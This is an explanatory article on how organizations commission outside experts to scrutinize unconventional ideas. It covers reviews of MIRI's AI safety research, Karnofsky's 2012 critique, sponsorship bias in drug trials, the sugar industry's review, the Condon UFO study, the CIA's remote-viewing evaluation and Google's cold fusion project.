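# Commissioning outside experts to scrutinize unconventional AI safety ideas

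## Why safety organizations pay outsiders to examine their ideas

In commissioned scrutiny, an interested organization selects outside experts to examine an idea, pays them to do so, or both. This matters in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, because many of its founding ideas are unconventional ones that no established discipline regularly reviews. A chemist with a new result can send it to a journal, where the editor finds independent referees. A small nonprofit that argues that future machines could wipe out humanity, or that a new theory of rational choice would help make them safe, has no obvious journal or referees, so it pays someone to examine its ideas, or a donor considering funding it does.

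Paying an expert makes them depend, at least a little, on people who care about the verdict. That dependence may influence the verdict whether or not the expert notices, an effect known as capture. A captured review can look just like an honest one, even in its polite reservations, so much of the skill in commissioning a review is arranging the work so that someone uninvolved can tell them apart.

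Two organizations appear in many of the documented cases. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy's 2016 explanation of a grant to MIRI, for several years the institute mostly wrote for the public, sought to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, chiefly a programme called Agent Foundations, which used mathematics to study how an idealized agent could reason and decide reliably.

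Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a large funder of AI safety work. It started as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it has supported AI safety since 2015 and has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion across all causes.

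### Why peer review seldom reaches these ideas

Peer review of an idea works only if someone submits it, a journal considers the subject within its scope, and an editor finds people who can judge it. The Singularity Institute's early work had trouble at all three stages.

Much of this work never went to a journal. In 2010 the institute itself published *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), a treatise of more than a hundred pages on rational choice by its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The treatise addressed a real dispute among philosophers. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will not take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the choice can no longer change the contents, while evidential decision theorists take only the closed one because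 people who do that end up rich. Yudkowsky proposed a new formal theory in which the player also takes only the closed box, but for a different reason, and claimed that it had advantages over both existing theories. Philosophers had argued about Newcomb's problem in print since 1969, so qualified readers existed, but they might not come across a treatise that the institute had published itself.

Some people around the institute thought this was the right policy. *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that articles on websites had drawn more attention than their journal counterparts, that journal papers take a lot of time and money, and that journals are unreceptive to novelty. The post adds that it is easier to collaborate with, and influence, academics who have already cleared the profession's hurdles. These are decent reasons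 if the aim is to spread an idea, but they do little to help anyone find out whether the idea is right, because a popular web article may have thousands of readers without any of them being responsible for finding its mistakes.

The mismatch with academic fields was also partly deliberate. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director in 2016, said the institute looked for questions that established methods do not suit, hoping that some deep problems are neglected rather than especially hard. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) wrote that such problems are "often an awkward fit for academia", which is part of the rationale for having a nonprofit work on them. But when a group chooses its research this way, fewer people are qualified to judge it. Open Philanthropy found relatively few people who clearly had the right background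 to evaluate MIRI's technical work.

When a MIRI idea did reach a journal, peer review could be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote up a successor to the 2010 theory, called functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best results. A philosophy journal asked Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, to review the paper. Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended accepting a resubmission after major revisions, and that the editors, who had already seen one round of revisions, rejected the paper. He thought the theory was wrong but did not count that against publication. He judged that the paper failed on clarity, on how it placed itself in the existing literature, and on the coherence of its arguments.

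One of Schwarz's complaints shows what a specialist can add. To apply the theory, an agent must suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not in fact give. Yudkowsky and Soares did not explain how to work out probabilities under that supposition. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so an agent who reasoned that way could conclude both that the closed box would be full and that it would be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares had flagged the gap as an open question, and Schwarz showed why a reader might think the theory needs an answer.

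Referee reports normally stay private, but Schwarz published one on functional decision theory to explain why the theory had such a hard time gaining traction among philosophers. The theory was publishable, since Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* ten years after Yudkowsky's treatise. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* observes that many people in the rationalist community took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had said little about it in public. Such silence is hard to interpret, because experts may have read an idea and found it hopeless, or they may never have read it.

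### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell faced that puzzle when donors asked about the Singularity Institute. He interviewed its staff in February 2011, when the institute was spending around $500,000 a year and two of its people were trying to publish papers in academic venues, partly for its "prestige". In the interview notes, Karnofsky (2011) accepted several of the institute's more controversial premises but doubted that its work would help. Because he knew little about AI research, he gave his own doubts little weight and looked instead at how people better placed to judge behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments. He said he had seen few knockdown replies, but perhaps only because the people best able to reply were "more or less ignoring you".

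The institute answered by naming supporters. The investor Peter Thiel had given it $250,000 in the past year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, found none and become a donor. In a separate exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn quoted an AI developer at Google who urged colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky. This is some evidence, particularly Tallinn's search, which was a real attempt to find a critic. But he was already sympathetic by the time he reported the result, and nobody could check his questions or the replies.

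In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. It made three objections to the institute's central argument, which was roughly that somebody may soon build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The AGI would act to maximize some numerical goal, called its utility function, and the result would be catastrophe unless that function was "Friendly", meaning reasonably compatible with what humans want.

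Karnofsky objected that even an AGI with a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the safety argument, he would put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also said the institute neglected the difference between an agent, which carries out the action it calculates to be best, and a tool, which only displays the calculation, as Google Maps displays a route. He thought the scenario was far more specific than it looked, and saw a better than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or nearly meaningless.

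Karnofsky's underlying complaint was about method. He thought the institute's arguments were "too vague" to refute, and did not claim to have refuted them, because the institute could reply in many ways and had not said which reply it would defend. He added that such enormously important claims, if well argued, should have attracted more impressive endorsements, and that the institute had passed up chances to test itself against anything outside its own judgement.

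Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and largely conceded. He wrote that the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In the comments under the post, he recalled telephoning the institute's advisers when he took the job. Most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice before, so the list of advisers had given the institute standing but almost no scrutiny.

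Karnofsky's post cost the institute nothing, and he owed it nothing. If anything, the institute depended on him, since he might one day recommend it to donors. His independence is a large part of why the concession carries weight. His weakness as a critic was his lack of expertise. He had long held back from arguing about the substance because he believed others were better qualified. He went ahead only after talking at length with the institute's supporters, reading everything they pointed him to and still finding no clear and compelling answer to his objections. Four years later, as head of Open Philanthropy, he helped run a review of MIRI's research for which the funder commissioned outside academics.

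### What a commission can buy

Karnofsky found that the institute lacked answers to serious objections, a precise statement of its case, and the support of respected people. To fill such gaps, an organization can pay outside experts for critique, formalization or legitimacy, and success looks different for each.

A critique succeeds when it identifies a particular step in the argument and gives a reason to doubt it that the commissioner had not already answered. The commissioner then has to reply, amend the idea or drop it. Schwarz's point about impossible suppositions is an example. A critique can therefore succeed completely even if the idea fails, and an organization that would consider this a waste of money probably wants something other than critique. A wholly favourable report is harder to assess. It is worth having if the reviewer tried hard to refute the argument, so the report needs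 to describe that attempt.

Formalization means restating an informal idea as definitions, theorems or a numbered argument that can be checked. It succeeds when an outsider can point to the exact premise they reject, and when supporters and opponents agree on what the claim implies. The 2012 dispute needed formalization. Karnofsky had to write his own summary of the institute's argument before he could criticize it. A commenter on his post suggested turning the claim that an advanced enough tool behaves like an agent into a theorem, trying to prove it and sending it to mathematicians and computer scientists, which would have been informative even if the proof had failed.

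An expert's formalization of an idea may be flawless but describe something other than the original idea. Karnofsky illustrated this risk with a comment by Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, that cryptographers have often proved a system secure and then discovered that their formal definition of "secure" was the wrong one.

Legitimacy is the standing an idea gains because respected people or institutions have worked on it. Organizations can reasonably want it, since researchers cannot read everything and use reputation to decide what to read. Paying for legitimacy succeeds when people who had ignored an idea begin to examine it, and when the respected person's public association with the idea matches what that person believes. Karnofsky applied the second condition strictly. Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were prominent supporters, but he judged from their talks that they disagreed with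 the institute's specific views. He asked for clear, on-record statements endorsing its arguments and did not count an appearance at the Singularity Summit as an endorsement.

A single contract can seek more than one of criticism, formalization and legitimacy, but each calls for a different kind of expert. The best critic may be obscure and hostile. Formalization requires someone patient and sympathetic enough to spend months working on another person's idea. Legitimacy depends on a well-known expert and, in most cases, a favourable comment. The need for a favourable comment makes legitimacy the riskiest of the three to pay for, because the commissioner benefits from a positive verdict whether or not it is true.

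### Where a commissioner can influence the result

A commissioner can make a favourable report likely without ever asking for one, through how it frames the question, which experts it chooses, how it pays them, what access it gives them and how it handles publication.

The question an organization asks its reviewers often determines their verdict. If an institute asks a mathematician whether its theorems are correct, the mathematician may truthfully say yes, and the institute may then advertise a favourable review of its research programme, even though nobody examined whether the programme is useful. The choice of reviewers can have the same effect. Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute was too inclined to take feedback seriously from people who already shared its preconceptions. Reviewers chosen for sharing those preconceptions can be sincere and still add almost nothing, because anyone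 could have predicted their verdict.

The size of the fee may influence a review less than the prospect of more work. A reviewer who hopes for a second contract has a reason to be gentle that a reviewer on a single fixed fee lacks. Research on science funding has found sponsorship bias, meaning that funded studies favour the funder more often than other studies do.

Access is the most awkward of the five because too little and too much both do damage. Soares believed that the intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems are very hard to convey, and that this was why its discussions with Open Philanthropy had to go so deep. If so, a reviewer who sees only the finished papers may reject a weaker idea than the one MIRI holds. But more conversation also gives the commissioner more chances to persuade, befriend or tire out the reviewer. Karnofsky talked at length with MIRI's supporters but based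 his published critique only on public material so that readers could check it.

Questions about publication include who may edit the report, who decides whether to publish it, and what happens to unpublished reports. A reviewer can show a draft to its subject and remain independent. Karnofsky did so, printed Muehlhauser's comment at the top of the post, and kept control of the text. Giving Muehlhauser a veto would have compromised that independence.

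### How much a verdict is worth

The likelihood ratio can measure all five kinds of influence on one scale. It is the probability of a verdict if the idea is sound, divided by the probability of the same verdict if the idea is not. Multiplying the odds that an idea is sound by this ratio gives the odds after the verdict. A verdict with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the reviewer is distinguished.

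Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 out of 100 unconventional ideas are sound. An independent reviewer who approves 70% of the sound ideas and 20% of the unsound ones would approve 21 sound ideas and 14 unsound ones, so an approved idea would have a 60% chance of being sound. A captured reviewer who approves 90% of the sound ideas and 70% of the unsound ones would approve 27 sound ideas and 49 unsound ones, so that chance would fall to about 36%.

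| Reviewer and verdict | Sound ideas (of 30) | Unsound ideas (of 70) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the idea is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, approves | 21 | 14 | 3.5 | 60% |
| Captured, approves | 27 | 49 | about 1.3 | about 36% |
| Independent, rejects | 9 | 56 | about 0.38 | about 14% |
| Captured, rejects | 3 | 21 | about 0.33 | 12.5% |

When a reviewer is captured, its approvals become much weaker evidence that an idea is sound, but its rejections remain strong evidence against an idea. In this example, they are slightly stronger evidence than an independent reviewer's rejections. However, the captured reviewer catches only 21 of the 70 unsound ideas, while the independent reviewer catches 56. A commissioner that wants to find its own errors will therefore miss many more of them if it hires a friendly expert, apart from any effect on the public.

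The main concern is the approval rate for unsound ideas. No report states this rate, so readers have to estimate it from how the commissioner handled the question, the people, the money, the access and the publication. It can be high even when every reviewer does the job properly. Suppose a commissioner hires three independent reviewers of the kind above, whose errors are unrelated, and publishes a favourable report if at least one of them writes one. A sound idea then has about a 97% chance of a published approval, and an unsound one has a 49% chance. The likelihood ratio falls from 3.5 to about 2, and the published approval raises the probability that the idea is sound to about 46%.

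## What payment does to findings: evidence from science funding

Unconventional ideas in AI safety are too few and too varied for anyone to measure how often paid reviewers approve unsound ones. Medicine offers better evidence because drug companies and independent funders pay for trials of the same kinds of product, and most researchers declare who funded them. Other researchers can sort the trials by funder and compare the findings.

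### How far sponsored drug trials favour the sponsor

In 2017, Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues. The review brought together 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total.

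The team expressed most of the differences as risk ratios. A risk ratio here is the share of industry-sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
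| Harms results favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Suppose 60 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured a product. At these ratios, about 76 out of 100 sponsored studies would report favourable efficacy results, and about 80 would draw favourable conclusions. The gap is moderate, and most of the favourable sponsored studies would have been favourable without sponsorship. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions. The confidence interval for harms is too wide to support any claim.

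Poor methods do not explain the gap. Medical reviewers have a standard checklist for spotting unreliable trials. It covers whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignments beforehand, lost track of many patients, or left out some of the outcomes. It also covers blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on any of these items except blinding, where the sponsored studies did better. A reviewer using that checklist would have had no reason to distrust the sponsored studies.

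The bias must therefore come in somewhere the checklist does not cover. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) gives the team's list of possible routes, including how a sponsor frames the question and designs the study, and what "spin" it puts on the conclusions. A company could, for instance, test its drug against too small a dose of a rival. Even if its researchers then ran the trial flawlessly and reported it honestly, the drug would look better than it is.

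A more innocent explanation is that companies pay to test drugs they already have good reason to think will work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. But that would not explain the last row of the table, which shows that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. A better drug should produce better results, with conclusions to match. Only six papers bear on this point, so the evidence is thin. The finding still matters a lot for commissioned scrutiny, because a review of an idea consists largely of conclusions.

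*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, looked more effective in animal studies without industry money than in those with it. Yet researchers with some industry money drew conclusions in favour of the statin more often, in 18 of 19 studies compared with 21 of 28 for those without it. The difference in conclusions is just small enough that it could be due to chance.

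A commissioned reviewer usually judges existing evidence or arguments, so literature reviews are a closer comparison than drug trials, which produce new data. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 reviews with no known industry sponsor. That is a risk ratio of about 17, but with only four sponsored reviews the confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 127, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The usual quality checks did not distinguish the sponsored reviews from the rest, since three of the four had a high risk of bias, as did 20 of the other 23.

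The Cochrane team's search ended in 2015, and newer trials show a similar tendency. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 trials with industry money. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The first percentage is only about 1.15 times the second, although the odds ratio is 2.9. Since all these trials had some industry money, the comparison probably understates the effect of having any.

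A bias as large as the one Cochrane found could make approval of an unconventional idea much less reliable, or leave its reliability unchanged. The independent reviewer in the earlier invented example approved 35 out of 100 ideas, of which 21 were sound. Multiplying the approvals by 1.34 gives 47. If all 12 extra approvals go to unsound ideas, the chance that an approved idea is sound falls from 60% to about 45%. If approvals of sound and unsound ideas rise in the same proportion, the chance stays at 60%. The trial data don't show which case is closer to the truth, because nobody has a separate list of the drugs that deserved approval. In either case, the bias is much milder than that of the captured reviewer in the same example, who approved 76 ideas.

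### The sugar industry's review of diet and heart disease

Historians need a sponsor's private papers to see how money affected a particular review, because an average over thousands of trials cannot show this. In 2016, Cristin Kearns and colleagues used such papers to reconstruct how the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body, paid for a review of diet and heart disease published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967.

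At the time, nutrition scientists had two rival explanations for rising rates of heart disease. John Yudkin, a British nutritionist, blamed sugar, while Ancel Keys, Fredrick Stare and Mark Hegsted blamed saturated fat and cholesterol. Stare, who chaired Harvard's nutrition department and had advised the foundation since 1965, was the senior author of the review it commissioned. According to *In defense of sugar*, the review stressed the uncertainty of the evidence against sugar and overstated the certainty of the evidence against saturated fat.

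A reviewer can bias a review without writing anything false. Early evidence on diet nearly always has weaknesses, so each criticism of a sugar study might be fair on its own. The bias comes from holding one side to a stricter standard, and a reader will notice it only by looking for the criticisms that the reviewer did not make of the other side.

Historians have disputed the claim that the industry bought this conclusion, and *The Impact of Free Sugar on Human Health* notes that some have contested the broader claim that industry pressure suppressed the evidence against sugar. The main question is whether the money changed anyone's mind. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* dates the industry's undisclosed funding of Keys and Stare to 1944. Two decades of grants may have made Stare reluctant to find fault with sugar, or the foundation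 may have kept supporting a scientist whose honest opinion suited it. The payment also doesn't show that the review had much influence. The fat theory had overtaken the sugar theory by the 1980s, but it had other prominent supporters and might have done so without this article.

The dispute about Stare's sincerity matters less than it seems to in deciding how far to trust the review, because even a sincere verdict is weak evidence if the sponsor could have predicted it. Readers could have allowed for this if they had known who was paying.

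The industry's later commissions had a different flaw. In the 1970s Amstar, then the largest sugar manufacturer, recruited an advisory council with Stare as a key member. *In defense of sugar* recounts that the council was to help Amstar "determine the validity" of attacks on sugar, so that it could refute the incorrect ones and take "corrective action when needed". This reasonably describes honest scrutiny, but it required the same people to judge the criticism and prepare the company's defence. The industry's efforts led to a purportedly independent series of papers in 1975. Outsiders can seldom examine a sponsor's motives this closely, because they depend on internal documents. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) also used such documents to study the industry's funding of animal research in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*.

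### The Air Force and the Condon study of UFOs

Sugar producers had an obvious stake in the answer, but a funder that pays to test a fringe claim may have a less obvious one, such as wanting to be rid of the subject. By 1966 the US Air Force had spent 19 years collecting reports of unidentified flying objects (UFOs). Enthusiasts accused it of hiding the truth, while other critics objected to its giving UFOs any attention. The Air Force paid the University of Colorado to investigate, under the physicist Edward Condon. Condon's *Summary of the Study* puts the first contract at $313,000 over 15 months. The work continued into 1968, and by May of that year the magazine *Look* was putting the cost at $500,000.

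On paper, the investigators had about as much independence as a funder can give. The Air Force guaranteed them "complete freedom" over their methods, agreed that the public would see the whole report, and opened its own records to them. The National Academy of Sciences agreed in advance to review the finished work. These terms appear in the preface to Condon (1968), in *Final Report of the Scientific Study of Unidentified Flying Objects*. But the preface also shows that Brian O'Brien, who had chaired the Air Force panel that proposed the study, advised, as chairman of an Academy committee, on whether Colorado was a suitable choice. The Air Force also picked the investigators itself, whereas some funders leave that choice to an arm's-length body.

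The original proposal was for teams at several universities to study a total of about 100 sightings a year, spending roughly ten working days on each. The Air Force combined the work into a single contract, and Condon had three teams of two, pairing a physical scientist with a psychologist where possible. He had hoped they would reach sightings in time to photograph and measure the objects, but most UFOs were gone within minutes, and the teams used tape recorders more than any other equipment. About 90% of reports turned out to have a plausible ordinary explanation. For example, one team identified Saturn as the UFO that a Colorado farmer saw land west of his farm nearly every evening at about six.

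Condon accepted a plausible ordinary explanation without proof, while many enthusiasts demanded certainty. In January 1968 about 30 people near Castle Rock, Colorado, reported UFOs, some with occupants. Two days later it emerged that two schoolboys had launched a hot-air balloon. A man in Florida who ran a UFO newsletter passed on the reports without the explanation. When challenged, he argued that nobody could be sure the balloon accounted for all of them. Investigators and enthusiasts had never agreed on what counted as explaining a sighting, so more fieldwork could not have settled their disagreement.

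Condon concluded that 21 years of UFO study had added nothing to scientific knowledge and that further extensive study was probably not justified, although he thought agencies should still consider specific proposals on their merits. He argued in part that scientists in the relevant fields had had ample opportunity to look into UFOs and had individually decided not to pursue them. But he also wrote in his summary that well-qualified scientists had paid almost no attention to UFOs between 1947 and 1966, which casts doubt on this argument. Their silence is as hard to interpret as that of the AI researchers who ignored the Singularity Institute.

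Before the report came out, a memo had already wrecked its standing with the readers who most needed persuading. Robert Low, the assistant dean who coordinated the project, had written the memo to two university administrators. *Aliens in the Skies* quotes him as saying the "trick" would be to present the work so that the public saw "a totally objective study" while scientists saw a group of non-believers doing their best to be objective. He told the administrators to expect the study to show that UFO sightings had no basis in reality. *The UFO Enigma* (Smith, 1976), a report for the US Congress, names the recipients as E. James Archer and Thurston Manning. Manning later vouched for the study's independence in the preface he signed.

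James McDonald, an Arizona professor who had investigated UFO reports, found a copy of the memo in the project's open files. The National Investigations Committee on Aerial Phenomena (NICAP), a private group that claimed about 12,000 members, broke off relations with the project in April 1968. *Look* then published "Flying Saucer Fiasco", which drew on interviews with two people from the project. Condon said the article contained falsehoods and misrepresentations.

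The memo is weaker evidence against the findings than its fame suggests. Low was an administrator trying to win over doubtful colleagues, and what he wrote does not change the fact that the farmer's UFO was Saturn. Klass (1986), in *The Condon UFO Study*, went further and argued that Condon and Low were the victims of a plot to mislead the public. NICAP was hardly neutral. By Condon's account, it warned its members from early on that the project might have been "hired to whitewash the Air Force", tried several times to influence the work, and called the study biased after those attempts failed.

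But few readers could check a report of well over a thousand pages, so they had to judge it partly by its authors' motives. The memo gave them reason to think the people in charge had chosen the conclusion in advance. The contract protected the study from the Air Force but not from the opinions of the university's own staff.

Some of the study's critics knew the subject well. Enigma Labs, a company that collects UFO sightings, says that some of the project's own researchers found Condon's conclusions at odds with the rest of the report. If so, the study had the same mismatch between results and conclusions that Lundh and colleagues found in sponsored trials. Condon acknowledged in *Conclusion (Summary of the Study, Condon Report)* that the speakers at a congressional symposium in July 1968 had leaned strongly towards more research. J. Allen Hynek, the astronomer who had advised the Air Force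 on UFOs since 1952, reviewed the report in *The Condon Report and UFOs* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1969) and founded a centre for UFO studies four years later. The Air Force did end its involvement with UFOs in 1969.

### A believer and a sceptic on remote viewing

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) handled the problem of prior opinions differently when it commissioned a review of remote viewing, making sure the panel included people on both sides. Remote viewing is the supposed ability to describe a place one has not visited. American intelligence agencies had funded research on it since the 1970s and had used remote viewers in real operations. In 1995 Congress asked the CIA to consider taking over the programme. The agency first hired the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a nonprofit research organization, to evaluate it. The contract was dated June and the final report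 29 September.

*An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995) describes how AIR recruited Jessica Utts, a statistician who had published work favourable to paranormal claims, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist and well-known sceptic. Each wrote an independent report on the same four questions: whether the experiments showed a statistically significant effect, whether its cause was paranormal, what mechanism might explain it, and whether it could be useful for intelligence work. The panel then held conference calls to find out where the two disagreed and why. If they could not settle a point, AIR's own researchers, who had no background in the subject, would say which position was better supported. Utts and Hyman were judging finished experiments, which is less ambitious than an adversarial collaboration, where opponents design a new test together.

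In a typical recent experiment, the viewer tried to describe a hidden photograph from *National Geographic*. A judge then ranked a set of photographs, usually five, by how well they matched the description. Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, agreed with Utts that the effects in the ten most recent experiments were too large and consistent to be statistical flukes, and that those experiments avoided the well-known flaws of earlier ones. This considerable concession is more convincing from Hyman than it would have been from a panel of believers.

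Utts and Hyman disagreed about what caused the results. Utts held that the evidence had established psychic functioning by the standards of any other science. Hyman replied that a result can differ from chance for many reasons, and that nobody had ruled out the ordinary ones. Both worried that most of the successful experiments had used the same viewers, targets and judge, and that the judge was typically the principal investigator, who knew the viewers well. Both wanted independent judges to repeat the scoring. AIR sided mainly with Hyman, reporting a statistically significant anomaly but no convincing demonstration that anything paranormal had caused it.

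Neither reviewer changed the other's mind. Utts saw little benefit in more experiments aimed at proof, because she thought people who rejected the existing data would reject new data too. But in a written reply she basically agreed with Hyman's account of where they differed, and disputed only three of his points. Hyman called her report perhaps the best defence of parapsychology he had come across. Unlike the Condon report, the two reports let an outsider see which facts both sides accept and exactly where they disagree.

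To help it decide what to do, the CIA had also asked AIR to consider usefulness separately from scientific validity. AIR interviewed the programme's manager, three viewers and seven representatives of the agencies that had requested viewings. The viewings were vague, often wrong on specifics, and had never guided an operation. Both Utts and Hyman doubted that anyone had shown effects strong and consistent enough for practical use. The recommendation to stop using remote viewing therefore did not depend on who was right about psychic powers.

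The arrangement had weaknesses. Utts had worked with the programme she was evaluating. Hyman had served on a National Research Council committee that found little or no support for remote viewing in 1988. David Goslin, AIR's president and the coordinator of the 1995 panel, had directed that committee's work. AIR nevertheless cited its neutrality on the subject as a reason for its selection. The timetable was tight. On 22 September, Mumford (1995) sent out a draft so that the recipient could "start to process things". In his covering letter, he called the conclusions "solid" and added that Hyman and Utts still needed to check the material.

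Hyman's report also describes how sponsors harmed the original research in ways that didn't require them to ask for a favourable finding. The principal investigator had to run experiments and add variables to suit the funding agencies, which spread a small budget over too many questions. Secrecy kept other laboratories from repeating the promising results and, for most of the programme's life, kept the reports from peer review. After more than twenty years, the programme had produced only ten experiments that Hyman considered adequate.

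### Google and cold fusion

When Google began funding a reinvestigation of cold fusion in 2015, it chose people without strong opinions on the subject. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons had announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Other laboratories could not reproduce the effect, and the subject became nearly taboo. Google's project cost about $10 million, according to *Google funds cold fusion research*. Google recruited four principal investigators, who assembled their own teams, and about 30 researchers took part. They worked out of the public eye, shared all their data and equipment, and reviewed each other's work before publishing.

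The researchers tested three of the field's most prominent claims. The clearest result concerned reports that certain metal powders give off unexplained heat in hydrogen gas. The team built instruments that could measure heat output at up to 1,200°C, and designed the tests to have a 98% chance of detecting a sample that produced about 10% more heat than it received. They ran 420 tests over 16 months, and in every one the heat output matched the energy input to within measurement error.

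A second claim was that pulses of heavy hydrogen fired at palladium produce tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that would be a sign of nuclear reactions. The team found no evidence of extra tritium. The third claim, which dated from the original experiments, was about excess heat. Proponents had reported it only when the palladium held more than 0.875 hydrogen atoms per palladium atom. All but one of the many electrodes the team tested in water-based solutions fell short of that level, and the researchers could not make stable samples above it, so they could not test the claim properly.

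The team reported all this in *Nature* in May 2019. According to Physics World's *'Cold case' of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), the experiments had found no evidence for cold fusion, but the researchers thought that scientists may have been "premature" in dismissing work on it. Matthew Trevithick, who managed the programme at Google, was one of the two people who wrote the *Nature* article, so the funder helped to write the report.

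The article's finding of no fusion deserves more trust than its recommendation to keep going. Trevithick admitted that the potentially huge payoff was part of the attraction for Google, so the result disappointed both the company and the researchers, and their reporting it is good evidence that they looked honestly. But researchers who have spent years building equipment for a subject, and a manager who has spent $10 million on it, have an interest in concluding that it deserves more work. They may well be right, but an outsider should check that recommendation more carefully than the rest of the article. The team made this easier by releasing its instrument designs and analysis software.

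Sceptics accepted the experiments but disagreed about the recommendation. David Williams, an electrochemist whose group had failed to replicate the 1989 claim, praised the work. Frank Close, an Oxford physicist who had also been involved in replication attempts, saw no good reason to pursue the idea and said he would withdraw his money from anyone who invested it this way. Ball later judged in *Has the case for fusion gone cold* that the team had been "vindicated" in its more modest hope that hydrogen inside palladium would lead to worthwhile science even without cold fusion. Believers had less reason to change their minds, since they can fairly reply that Google's researchers hardly ever got enough hydrogen into the palladium to test the original claim.

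## Splitting the question: the 2016 review of MIRI's research

When the CIA commissioned its review of remote viewing, it asked separately whether the effect was real and whether it was useful. Open Philanthropy went further in 2016, when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI, by putting different questions about MIRI's research to different people. Outside computer scientists judged whether the results were new and difficult, and advisers who knew about AI safety judged whether such results would make advanced AI less dangerous.

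Splitting the question eased the shortage of qualified reviewers, since a professor who has never thought about AI risk can still tell whether a theorem is new. Open Philanthropy also had less of a conflict of interest than the sugar industry had, because it was paying for a review of somebody else's idea and a bad verdict would save it money.

### Who judged what

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all from the Agent Foundations programme. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that leaned towards newer staff. It wanted to know what an extra researcher might contribute, and to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who was now one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. These precautions were sensible, but they meant that the five results were not chosen on quality alone. In the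 comments under MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, Nate Soares wrote that MIRI had also sent Open Philanthropy a paper that a leading AI conference accepted, and that Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

Open Philanthropy then commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, described their task in an email that Soares later published. They were to assess whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, and how difficult and significant the results were. By significance he meant only whether the results improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited time. He did not want the professors' views on AI risk.

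Beckstead put the question about risk to four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. He first asked them how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, leaving aside whether the agenda was any good, and then how helpful more work of this kind would be in addressing AI risk.

The advisers were independent of MIRI but not neutral. As MIRI (2016) noted, all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed safety research much closer than MIRI's to mainstream machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They had already chosen to work on other problems, and reviewers who share a background may share its blind spots.

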